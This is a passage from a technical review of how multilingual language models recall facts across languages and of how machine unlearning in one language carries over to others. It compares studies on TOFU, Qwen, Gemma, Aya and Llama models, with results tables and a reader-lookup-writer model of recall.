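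Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling the training text. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing the evidence for 500 facts. The mildest filter removed only sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Einstein and physics. The strictest removed every sentence that mentioned the subject. They then gave the model Persian sentences with five possible completions each and checked which completion it assigned the highest probability.

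In the strictest version, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. This was clearest when the wrong options were near misses, such as other cities in the same region. The model scored much higher when the wrong options were chosen at random, because one can guess an Iranian city from a Persian name without knowing where the person was born. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over.

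This is a hard case because the model had only 572 million parameters and Persian and English share no script. Removing every mention of a person also leaves the model without practice in reading the name in Persian script, so it may fail before it reaches the fact. Finding where such a failure arises requires examining the steps of recall separately.

### From the subject to the answer

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Studies of English models have divided recall into three steps. Given "The capital of France is", the model first gathers information about France at the token "France". Information about the subject and the relation ("capital of") then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, the later layers extract "Paris".

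Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, checked whether the same steps occur in multilingual models. In one experiment they added random noise to the subject's name, which spoils the answer, and then restored parts of the noise-free run to see which ones recovered the answer. In EuroLLM (9 billion parameters), restoring the early feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name had a strong effect, much as in English models, and the pattern was very similar across languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) did not show this effect.

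They patched the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into other prompts, one layer at a time, to find out at which layers language matters. The results in the table come from patches in the middle layers, after the model has processed the question but before it has selected an answer.

| English source prompt | Target prompt | Answer | What the copied state already contained |
|---|---|---|---|
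| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but no answer |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (France's official language is) | París | The relation, but no answer language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (Germany's capital is) | Berlin, in English | The relation and the answer language, but no answer |

The "París" result occurs at earlier layers than the English "Berlin". In XGLM and EuroLLM, therefore, the last token first receives the relation, then the answer language, and only then the answer. This differs from the conclusion of Dumas and colleagues that the model determines the output language first. In their experiments, however, the source and target prompts both asked for a translation, so a separate step for the relation could not have shown up. (In a third model, mT5, which reads the prompt with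 a separate set of layers, relation and language seem to arrive together.)

The English "Berlin" matters most for unlearning because it shows that what the model gathered about Germany while reading Spanish can support an answer in English. Germany came from the Spanish prompt, and the task of naming a capital in English came from the English state.

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extraction depends on language because the model already represents the answer language before extraction begins. That order alone doesn't prove that extraction depends on language. A model could extract a language-neutral answer, represent the answer language separately, and combine the two at the end.

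The experiments also covered only facts that the models got right, so they trace the path only in cases where it works. EuroLLM gave 2,332 correct answers in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. The team left Japanese out for this model because it had too few correct answers.

### Where the path breaks

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied failures of cross-lingual recall in *Lost in Multilinguality*. When they asked Llama-2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

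Comparing hidden states for pairs of questions in different languages showed where these steps occur. The paired questions asked for the same fact, for the same relation with different subjects (such as the capitals of Canada and Spain), or for different relations. At around layer 9 of 32, the states for different relations diverged, a sign that the model had identified the kind of fact requested. From layer 12, the states for different subjects also diverged as the model moved towards an answer. Translations of the same question kept similar states until about layer 28, where the model began to put the answer into a particular language.

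When Llama-2 answered wrongly, the correct answer usually still rose in the logit-lens ranking in the middle layers, but a wrong one ranked above it near the end. The team then replaced the last layers with a simple linear map, fitted separately for each language on questions the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model. The hidden state must already have contained the facts behind the newly correct answers, because the map was not fitted on those questions. But this change removed only about 15% of each model's errors.

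*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces most errors to an earlier stage, before the model translates its answer into the target language. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 21.3% of the paper's questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the right answer in English around layer 21, but the model then failed to produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right answer was never the top prediction in any language.

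A model of this size may not have some of these facts at all, but two interventions showed that it had others. The first took the average hidden state from prompts that begin with five worked examples and added it at layer 3, which made the right English answer appear more often in the middle layers. The second took the average difference in hidden state between translating a word and recalling a fact and added it at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English intermediate answers that carried through to the final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average. Each vector was the same for every language and every kind of fact, so neither could have supplied the answers.

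Even when the model has the fact, a question in another language can therefore fail because it doesn't trigger the lookup, or because the lookup succeeds but the answer is lost afterwards. Wang and colleagues emphasise the second kind of failure partly because they selected facts that the model got right in English.

The balance may also depend on model size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to compare the answer options in the question's language with their English translations. In the smaller models, including Gemma 2 9B, the middle layers favoured the English versions. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, the middle layers came to favour the question's own language. The more a model favoured that language, the less accurate and consistent its answers tended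 to be, though the link was weaker in larger models.

Lim and colleagues infer that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. The logit lens cannot establish this, because a shared fact might lie closer to German words when the question is in German. Anthropic also found more shared features in the larger of the two models it compared. But steering gives the inference some support. When Lim and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards those for English questions, small models became more accurate and their answers agreed more with their English ones, while large models gained little.

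This complicates the unlearning experiments of Xiang and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The two models are similar in size but fall on opposite sides by this measure.

Models can also answer more accurately if they work through a question in another language first. The ECLeKTic benchmark consists of questions about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on ECLeKTic was 38.4% when the model worked in the language of the question, 44.6% when it went through another language first, and 50.6% when it combined 13 such paths. Thirteen attempts would probably beat one even in a single language, so the gain from 44.6% to 50.6% may have little to do with changing languages. The gain from 38.4% to 44.6% is harder to explain by extra attempts.

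### Answering in the language of training

The experiments above used facts from ordinary training text, which may have stated them in several languages. To remove this uncertainty, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on facts about TOFU's fictional authors, each copy in a different language. Before any unlearning, they asked each copy about the authors in all five languages.

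A second model scored each answer by judging whether the answer and the reference imply each other. It agreed with human raters on 89% of a sample. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions but 10 to 15 on questions in the other four languages. The models that had learned the facts in another language showed the same gap. Scores in the training language ranged from 82 to 99, and no score in any other language exceeded 16.

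The team then asked the questions again, telling each model to reply in the language it was trained in. The table below shows the results for the model trained in English. The last column adds the gain to the original score, assuming both come from the same questions.

| Language of the question | Score when answering in that language | Gain from answering in English | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
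| German | 11 | +61 | 72 |
| Russian | 15 | +30 | 45 |
| Chinese | 14 | +29 | 43 |
| Turkish | 10 | +27 | 37 |

Requesting the answer in a different language helped a great deal, which it should not have done if the German question could not reach the fact. To Xiang and colleagues, this suggests that the question does reach the fact and the model then fails to express it in German. They also report that, in most layers, the hidden states for an English question and its translation are about equally similar whichever answer language they request. The similarity differs only in the late layers. They caution that similar hidden states don't show that the model is retrieving the same fact. Some of the late difference is also to be expected, because two runs that are both about to produce English should have similar hidden states at the end.

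The German result is also the largest gain among the 20 combinations of training and question language. Changing the answer language raised scores by an average of 20 points, about a quarter of the average 81-point gap between the training language and the others. For a model trained in German, it added only 5 points on Russian questions. Either the model fails on most questions in a new language before it begins to write, or the instruction to switch languages often doesn't work.

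Even the large gain for German has other possible explanations. TOFU answers tend to repeat the question. For example, when asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, the fine-tuned model restates the city and date before giving the name. If it replies in English, it has restated the German question in English before it reaches the fact, and can continue much as it would after an English question. The gain would then come from having the question in English rather than from the fact being easier to express in English.

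The instruction to answer in English might also change the processing from the start. Lu and colleagues' first vector is a general signal with no information about the fact, yet it can make a lookup succeed.

A third possibility is that the model stored something close to the wording of the English sentences, which it saw six times during fine-tuning. To score well in German, the model has to give an answer that means the same as a machine translation it has never seen, including any translated book titles. Some of its German answers may contain the fact but not match that translation. The scoring model is unlikely to be the cause, since it agreed with human raters almost as often in German (87%) as in English (88%).

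A stricter version of the test would ask for the name or the prize alone, so that the model cannot restate the question. It would also include English questions with German answers. If the problem is expressing the fact in German, the model should do almost as badly on these as on German questions with German answers.

### Neurons that serve one language

If models have separate machinery for reading and writing each language, it should be possible to find that machinery and switch it off. Most attempts look at neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward parts. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how often each neuron is active on Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. They scored each neuron with the same entropy measure that Harrasse and colleagues later used for features. The score is low when one or two languages account for most of the neuron's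 activity. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those seldom active in any language.

In Llama-2 70B, which has 80 layers, about 23,000 neurons qualified, and most of them were near the two ends. The second layer had about 7,000 and each of the last four had more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. The team then switched off the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the average score for Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Switching off random neurons instead left it at 4.18. Switching off one language's neurons also lowered scores in related languages. Without the French neurons, the Spanish average fell from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as far as it did without the Spanish neurons.

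In one example, with the model's Chinese neurons turned off, its description of standing on the summit of Mount Everest was a jumble of traditional characters, English sentences and half-spelled names. But the model still wrote as an excited climber at the top, so the language was damaged far more than the content. This is only one answer, and the grades don't separate fluency from knowledge, so the experiment can't show how many facts the model lost.

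*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* comes closer to distinguishing reading from writing. It scores each neuron by how far its output moves a hidden state towards a target. In layers 1 to 20, the target is the average of English and the other language, which stands for the shared space. In layers 21 to 32, it is the average for the other language alone. When Tezuka and Inoue switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in layers 1 to 20 of Llama 3 8B, 0.2% of the model's total, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were hardly more similar than those of two unrelated sentences. For Dutch and Italian, which are closer to English, more of this gap in similarity remained. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

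The test is partly circular, since the neurons were chosen for moving states towards the shared region. The overlaps between languages are more informative. Of the top neurons that move Japanese or Dutch into the shared space, 39% do so for both languages, compared with 23% of the top neurons that move the result back out. For Dutch and Italian, the figures are 75% and 51%. Languages therefore seem to have more overlap in the neurons that move states into the shared space than in those that move them out, and related languages seem to have more overlap in both.

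A neuron can be active on Chinese text even if the model doesn't need it to process that text. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) therefore select neurons by how much performance drops when they are switched off. For English, Chinese and Vietnamese, switching off the neurons selected for one language hurts that language most, while the others keep much, but not all, of their performance. Le and Li describe these neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

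*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separates neurons that respond to a culture from those that respond to its language. Switching off the neurons that respond only to the culture harmed the model's ability to predict text about that culture about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons. By this measure, much of what the model has learned about a culture lies outside the neurons for its language. However, predicting text about a culture is a much looser test of knowledge than stating a particular fact.

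In most of this work, English has unusually few neurons of its own. Llama-2 70B had only 836 English-specific neurons, against 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also finds that English has the fewest in every model it covers, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil have very high shares in some. English probably relies on neurons that other languages also use, so it may be hard to damage the English path alone.

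### Readers, a lookup and writers

For the purposes of unlearning, the path can be reduced to three parts. Each language has a reader, which turns the question into a shared representation of the subject and the relation. All languages use the same lookup, which finds the answer. Each language also has a writer, which puts the answer into words. If the parts fail independently, the probability of a correct answer to a question in language $q$, given in language $a$, is

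$$P(q, a) = r_q \, f \, w_a,$$

where $r_q$, $f$ and $w_a$ are the probabilities that the reader, the lookup and the writer succeed.

Treating the scores of Xiang and colleagues as rough probabilities, one can estimate how each part compares with its English counterpart. German and English questions, both answered in English, differ only in the reader:

$$\frac{r_{\text{German}}}{r_{\text{English}}} = \frac{72}{93} \approx 0.77$$

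German questions answered in German or in English differ only in the writer:

$$\frac{w_{\text{German}}}{w_{\text{English}}} = \frac{11}{72} \approx 0.15$$

So nearly all the loss for German is in the writer. For Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the reader reaches only 0.40 to 0.48 of the English figure and the writer 0.27 to 0.33, so both steps contribute to the loss. The model also predicts that English questions answered in German should score about $93 \times 0.15 \approx 14$, a result that Xiang and colleagues do not report. A much higher score would mean that the German writer works well enough and that answering in English helps for one of the other reasons.

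Unlearning could block one part of this path, but the block must affect only the facts in the forget set. Switching off all the Chinese neurons would remove a fact from the model's Chinese answers, but it would also ruin the rest of its Chinese. A narrower block could, for example, be triggered only by one author's name. The table shows how blocking each part would affect a fact the model could recall in every language before unlearning.

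| What unlearning blocks | What fails | What still works | Is the answer readable in the middle layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English reader | English questions, in any answer language | Questions in other languages, even with English answers | Not for English questions, but for all others |
| The shared lookup | Everything | Nothing | No |
| The English writer | English answers, whatever the language of the question | Answers in other languages, even to English questions | Yes, for all questions |
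| All writers | Everything | Nothing | Yes, for all questions |
| The English copy, if each language has its own | English questions | Questions in other languages | Not for English questions, but for all others |

Asking a question in one language and requesting the answer in another can distinguish the first row from the third. In the Goncourt example, the English question failed and the French one succeeded, which fits both rows. If the question were in French and the answer requested in English, the model would still give the answer if the block were on reading English, but not if it were on writing English. Ordinary multilingual tests miss this difference because they keep the question and the answer in the same language.

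Only examining a model's internals can show whether the lookup of a fact is blocked or all the components that write out the answer are blocked. In both cases, the model fails every question in every language, so testing it in any combination of languages can't distinguish them. A blocked lookup may mean the fact has been removed, while blocking all the writing components certainly only suppresses it.

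TOFU answers rarely begin with the fact, so to see "Goncourt" in the logit lens, an experimenter has to supply the opening words of the answer, which are themselves in a particular language. If the answer is missing from the readout, that is only weak evidence that unlearning removed it. In the errors that Lu and colleagues examined, the right answer was usually missing from the middle layers even though the model had not undergone unlearning. The experimenter therefore has to compare the readout with one from before unlearning.

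The last row describes a model in which each language has learned the fact separately. Removing the English copy then produces the same behavior and the same readout as blocking the English reader of a shared fact. But blocking the reader leaves the only copy of the fact in place, while removing the English copy deletes one of several. Real models may well fall between these two cases. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, describes a fact as a shared part plus smaller remainders specific to each language.

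Teaching the fact in one language rules out separate copies, but it makes the rest of the table hard to test. The model that Xiang and colleagues trained in English scored 11 on German questions with German answers, so unlearning could lower that score by at most 11 points, whichever part it blocked. The model scored about 72 on German questions with English answers, so a much larger drop is possible there. But that drop wouldn't show whether unlearning had blocked the lookup or the part that writes English, since blocking either would make the model fail. Teaching the fact in several languages raises the scores and allows all the comparisons, but it may create a separate copy for each language.

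## When does unlearning in one language carry over to others?

Experiments on the transfer of forgetting involve three choices of language: one for teaching the facts, one for unlearning and one for the questions. Researchers have made these choices differently, which may be one reason why some report wide transfer and others very little. To compare their results, it helps to express transfer as the share of a score that unlearning takes away:

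$$T(u \to q) = \frac{s_q^{\text{before}} - s_q^{\text{after}}}{s_q^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $u$ is the unlearning language, $q$ is the query language and $s_q$ is the model's score on the forget set in language $q$. In the study with the Goncourt example, unlearning in English lowered the probability of the correct French answers from 0.96 to 0.24, so $T$ was 0.75. A negative $T$ means the model gives the unwanted answers more often than before. The measure is unreliable when the score before unlearning is low. If a model scores 10 out of 100 on forty questions, a fall of 4 points gives $T = 0.4$ but is a change of fewer than two questions.

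### The first studies

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) were the first to look for such transfer, in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They used small multilingual models from the XGLM and BLOOM families, with up to 3 billion parameters, and did not teach them anything beforehand. The forget set was 32 sentences in one experiment and 32 facts in another, all available in many languages. For the sentences, they measured how often the model's top prediction was the actual next token. Unlearning in English alone hardly lowered this figure in BLOOM's other languages, and they concluded that unlearning does not transfer automatically.

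However, the experiment provides little evidence about unlearning facts, because the models showed no sign of having memorised these specific sentences. Before unlearning, BLOOM-3B predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English forget set and 36.6% in a test set of similar sentences. These scores mostly reflect a general ability to predict English, and there is no reason to expect that making the model worse at 32 English sentences would make it worse at French.

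Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained models on specific false information so that they could test unlearning it. They added an invented detail to each of 100 news stories, such as a claim that the Museum of Modern Art's exhibition of AI art contained subliminal messages. They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on true versions of the stories in English and false versions in one language, a different one for each copy. The languages were English, four with plenty of training text (German, French, Chinese and Russian), and four with little (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). They then asked 100 questions about the invented details in every language, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer repeated the false story.

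They used gradient difference on newly written articles for unlearning, so the model was not simply forgetting the sentences it had trained on. When the false stories had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. The table shows how the number of false answers changed when the stories had been in another language.

| Unlearning language | English questions | Questions in the stories' language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
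|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| The stories' language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | Not given separately | +25% | +117% |
| English and the stories' language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

Lu and Koehn take the rises to suggest that unlearning pushes false information out of one language and into others. But some of these percentages are based on small numbers. The model that learned the stories in Hausa gave 82 false answers to Hausa questions but at most 11 in any other language, and a rise of 117% from 11 is 13 more answers out of 100. Gradient difference also kept training the model on true articles about the same events, which may have made it more likely to produce text about them at all. The last row matters more in practice because it shows that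 unlearning in two languages was enough to clear the false information from nine, provided that one of the two was the language in which the model had learned the stories.

### Facts learned in one language

Xiang and colleagues varied all three languages. They used the five copies of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, which had each learned the TOFU facts in one language, and trained each copy to say "I don't know" about two authors (40 questions) in each of the five languages in turn. The table shows scores for questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts, averaged over five pairs of authors. The scale is 0 to 100, as before.

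| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The most surprising entry is the 55-point drop in Turkish after unlearning in English. The model had learned these facts only in Turkish and scored 11 when asked about them in English, so unlearning in English trained it to withhold answers it could rarely give. Even so, it lost more than half of the facts it could recall in Turkish. The loss was specific to the forget set, since Turkish scores for the other authors fell by only 2 points.

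A model answering a Turkish question in Turkish uses neither its English reader nor its English writer, so unlearning in English must have changed something that Turkish also uses. That could be the lookup, but it could equally be something that recognises the author's name and triggers a refusal. Finding where in the model the change happens requires measurements at each layer.

Xiang and colleagues also found that transfer tends to be stronger between languages where answering in the training language had helped most. Across the 20 language pairs, the correlation was 0.50 (0.60 for ranks). They take this as a sign that both effects depend on a shared representation. However, a common script could produce much of the correlation, because English, German and Turkish all use the Latin alphabet, and pairs of these three have several of the largest values for both effects.

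Most of the table shows much weaker transfer than the Turkish case. Across the 20 combinations of different languages, the score fell by an average of 13 points, and unlearning in other languages had no clear effect on facts learned in Chinese. In the same experiment with Gemma 2 9B, the average fall was 29 points. Unlearning in English cut the score by 83 points for facts learned in Turkish, 79 for German, 60 for Russian and 42 for Chinese. The Gemma results come from single runs, whereas the team repeated the Qwen runs.

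Gemma is also useful because its knowledge spread further before unlearning. After learning the facts in English, it scored 86 on German questions, where Qwen scored 11. This makes it possible to ask whether unlearning in the language of learning also removes what has spread to other languages. In five cases, Gemma scored above 40 in a language in which it had not learned the facts:

| Facts learned and unlearned in | Query language | Score before | Change | $T$ |
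|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | German | 86 | −73 | 0.85 |
| English | Russian | 47 | −40 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | Russian | 47 | −40 | 0.85 |
| German | English | 53 | −48 | 0.91 |
| Russian | German | 62 | −48 | 0.77 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were learned in also removed most of the knowledge that had spread to other languages. However, unlearning in a language the facts had spread to often left the original knowledge largely intact. For example, Gemma scored 62 in German on facts it had learned in Russian, but unlearning them in German lowered its Russian score only from 90 to 88.

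Lu and Koehn's results agree with this for stories learned in English, where unlearning in English worked in every language. Their results differ for stories learned in other languages. Unlearning in the stories' own language left English answers slightly more contaminated than before, whereas in Gemma it removed nine-tenths of the English score for facts learned in German. The unlearning method probably doesn't explain the difference, because gradient ascent also removed 39 of those 53 points. A more likely explanation is that Lu and Koehn's models were trained on a hundred true English articles about each story. These gave the models plenty of English knowledge about the same events, which may have given them a separate way to reach the false details in English.

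### Does each language have its own copy?

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse 8B the facts in all ten of their languages, which may have created a separate copy in each language and so weakened transfer. Xiang and colleagues' data can be used to check this, because they also taught models the facts in all five of their languages at once. The table compares the average falls over the same 20 pairs of unlearning and query language.

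| Model | Facts learned only in the query language | Facts learned in all five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 points | 20 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 points | 20 points |

Transfer became weaker in Gemma, as expected if the model stores separate copies of the facts. In Qwen it became stronger in 15 of the 20 pairs, which is hard to explain if the copies are independent. Unlearning in English may have more to remove when the model can answer in English, and this may outweigh the effect of any extra copies. Teaching the facts in several languages evidently affects transfer, but it doesn't consistently weaken it, and it cannot by itself explain why the studies disagree.

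In the Qwen model that had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score by 5 to 8 points. Unlearning in all three together lowered it by 58 points, far more than the sum of the separate effects, although the margin of error is 20 points either way. Scores for the retained authors fell by at most 2 points. If the model stored a fully separate copy of the facts in Chinese, unlearning in the other three languages should have left that copy intact.

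The combined run also trained the model on three times as many examples. A model that learns to refuse questions about an author in three languages may learn a general rule of refusing them in any language. That would still need some representation of the author that Chinese shares, but it would not mean the model has lost the fact.

### How much transfer is there from English?

In a third study, *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) also taught the model the material in every language. Llama-3.1-8B learned the answers to 203 high-school chemistry questions, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in seven languages. As a baseline for their own method, they then applied gradient ascent to all layers, using questions in only one language.

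| Query language | Accuracy before | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 28% | 86% |
| Spanish | 74% | 55% | 74% |
| Portuguese | 74% | 43% | 74% |
| German | 68% | 48% | 68% |
| French | 78% | 49% | 78% |
| Italian | 80% | 49% | 80% |
| Hindi | 64% | 48% | 2% |

Unlearning in English lowered accuracy by 16 to 31 points in the other languages. Unlearning in Hindi wiped out the Hindi answers but did not affect the other languages. It also halved Hindi accuracy, from 23% to 11%, on the history and law questions that the model was supposed to keep, while accuracy on those questions did not change in the other languages. Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning carries over from high-resource languages and stays isolated in low-resource ones. Hindi alone is weak evidence for the claim about low-resource languages, and others behave differently,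 as the Aya results below show.

These three studies can be compared because each includes models that learned the facts in every test language and then underwent unlearning only in English.

| Model | Unlearning method | Forget set | Share of score lost in English | Average share lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 40 questions | 93% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 40 questions | 100% | 54% |
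| Aya-Expanse 8B | Gradient difference | 40 questions | 100% | 45% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | Gradient difference with KL term | 40 questions | 100% | 54% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | NPO | 40 questions | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 203 questions | 67% | 33% |

The KL term is an extra penalty that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to those of the original model. The comparison is rough because the scores measure agreement in meaning for Qwen and Gemma, the probability of the correct answer for Aya, and accuracy for Llama. With one exception, though, unlearning in English removed about a third to a half of the knowledge in other languages, and the studies' descriptions of their results differ more than the results do.

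Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe the effects of unlearning as "predominantly language-specific", with limited transfer. Their ratios support this for one of the three methods. The table gives the probability after unlearning as a fraction of the probability before, averaged over all ten unlearning languages.

| Method | Forgotten facts, unlearning language | Forgotten facts, other nine languages | Retained facts, other nine languages |
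|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Gradient difference with KL term | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| NPO | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With the KL term, answers in the other languages lost more than half of their original probability on average. English answers about the forgotten authors kept only 20% of theirs after unlearning in Russian and 6% after unlearning in Indonesian. General damage to the model doesn't explain these losses, because English answers about the retained authors kept 87% and 83%, respectively.

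Even these ratios understate the transfer, because the goal is the level of a model that never learned the facts, which is above zero. In the Russian case, the English probability fell from 0.98 to 0.19, and that level was 0.09, so unlearning covered

$$\frac{0.98 - 0.19}{0.98 - 0.09} \approx 0.89$$

of the distance to ignorance. For Hindi questions after English unlearning by gradient difference, the same calculation gives 0.18. "Language-specific" is a fair description of the Hindi result and a poor one of the English result.

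The probabilities are also averages per token, so small changes look harmless. If every token of a 20-token answer keeps 0.91 of its probability, the whole answer keeps $0.91^{20}$, or about 0.15. The model may still write the correct answer, though, because each token can remain the most likely one. A study that scores written answers could therefore find no transfer where one that scores probabilities finds a good deal.

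### Script, language family and grammar

Transfer depends on which languages are involved. Xiang and colleagues chose languages that separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They conclude that both affect transfer. In Qwen, unlearning in English lowered scores by 41 points for facts learned in German, 55 for Turkish, 10 for Russian and 0 for Chinese. The effect of script is large, but the evidence for family is the gap between Russian and Chinese, which the margins of error (3 and 7 points) nearly close.

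The Aya results cover more language pairs. For each pair, the table below gives the fraction of the original probability that remained in the second language after unlearning in the first with gradient difference, then the fraction that remained in the first after unlearning in the second.

| Languages | Same family? | Same script? | First → second | Second → first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.33 |
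| English, Indonesian | No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| English, Korean | No | No | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Japanese, Korean | No | No | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| English, Russian | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Arabic, Farsi | No | Yes | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Arabic, Hebrew | Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| English, Farsi | Yes | No | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| English, Hindi | Yes | No | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Language family is a poor predictor of how well unlearning transfers. English is related to Hindi and Farsi but not to Indonesian, yet transfer is much stronger between English and Indonesian than between English and Hindi or Farsi. Script is a better predictor, but it doesn't explain why English and Korean affect each other almost as much as English and French do.

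A shared script may help unlearning carry over simply because names are spelled similarly. TOFU questions usually contain the author's name. In French and Indonesian, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti becomes "Basil Mahfouz al-Koweïtien" and "Basil Mahfouz al-Kuwait", which share most of their letters, and probably many tokens, with the English version. In Russian or Chinese, the name is normally written in a different script. Unlearning that makes the model react to the spelling of a name would transfer well between languages with the same alphabet, even if it left the shared concept unchanged. Korean is a counterexample only if the translated questions spell the names in Korean letters. Writing the same questions in a different alphabet, without changing the language, would separate the effect of spelling from that of language.

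Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by comparing transfer with three measures of distance between languages from a linguistic database. Transfer was most strongly linked to distance in syntax (how sentences are built). The greater this distance, the more probability the model still gave the forgotten answers, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for the inventory of speech sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for other features of pronunciation.

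Syntactic distance accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation in transfer (the square of the first figure). The test covers 90 ordered pairs made from only ten languages, so one unusual language, such as Hindi, which transfers poorly in both directions, affects 18 of them. The team calculated its very small p-values as if the pairs were independent, though many share a language. The team also did not test whether syntax still matters after accounting for script.

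### Does the amount of training text decide?

Lu and Koehn, as well as Li and colleagues, group languages by how much training text they have. Xiang and colleagues also consider training text and conclude that unlearning transfers best from languages with a large share of it, naming English and Chinese. However, their results support this only for English. The table shows the average drop that unlearning in each language caused in the other four.

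| Unlearning language | Qwen, facts learned in the query language | Qwen, facts learned in all five | Gemma, facts learned in the query language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 30 | 66 |
| German | 14 | 24 | 32 |
| Russian | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Chinese | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Turkish | 5 | 20 | 23 |

Chinese ranks second to last in every column, although Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese text. In the second and third columns, the three languages with the Latin alphabet rank highest. Similarly, in the Aya results, Arabic and Japanese belong to the group with the most resources but transfer less than Indonesian, which belongs to the group with the fewest. A lack of training text therefore cannot, at least on its own, explain why Hindi was isolated in Llama.

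English may still have a special role in models that rely on it heavily. In the Gemma model that learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 76 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by 14. For Russian and English, the corresponding drops were 39 and 9 points. A shared concept space that lies closest to English would explain this asymmetry. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation, attributing transfer to overlapping sets of parameters and asymmetry to their incomplete alignment.

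In Aya, the asymmetry mostly disappears or runs the other way. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues point to English and Russian, where the KL variant left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian after English unlearning and 0.20 in English after Russian unlearning. But the two ratios are nearly equal with plain gradient difference (0.50 and 0.46) and with NPO (0.84 and 0.85). They also contrast a strong effect of Farsi on Arabic (0.31) with what they call a marginal effect of Arabic on Farsi, but the second ratio is 0.46, so unlearning in Arabic still removed more than half of the probability in Farsi.

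In their Goncourt example, another supposed asymmetry, unlearning in French destroyed the English answer about the prize, and the model invented a "Kaitan Mahfouz Award". But over the whole forget set, unlearning in English with the same method damaged French slightly more than unlearning in French damaged English, so single answers are a weak guide to the direction of transfer.

### Unlearning method and strength

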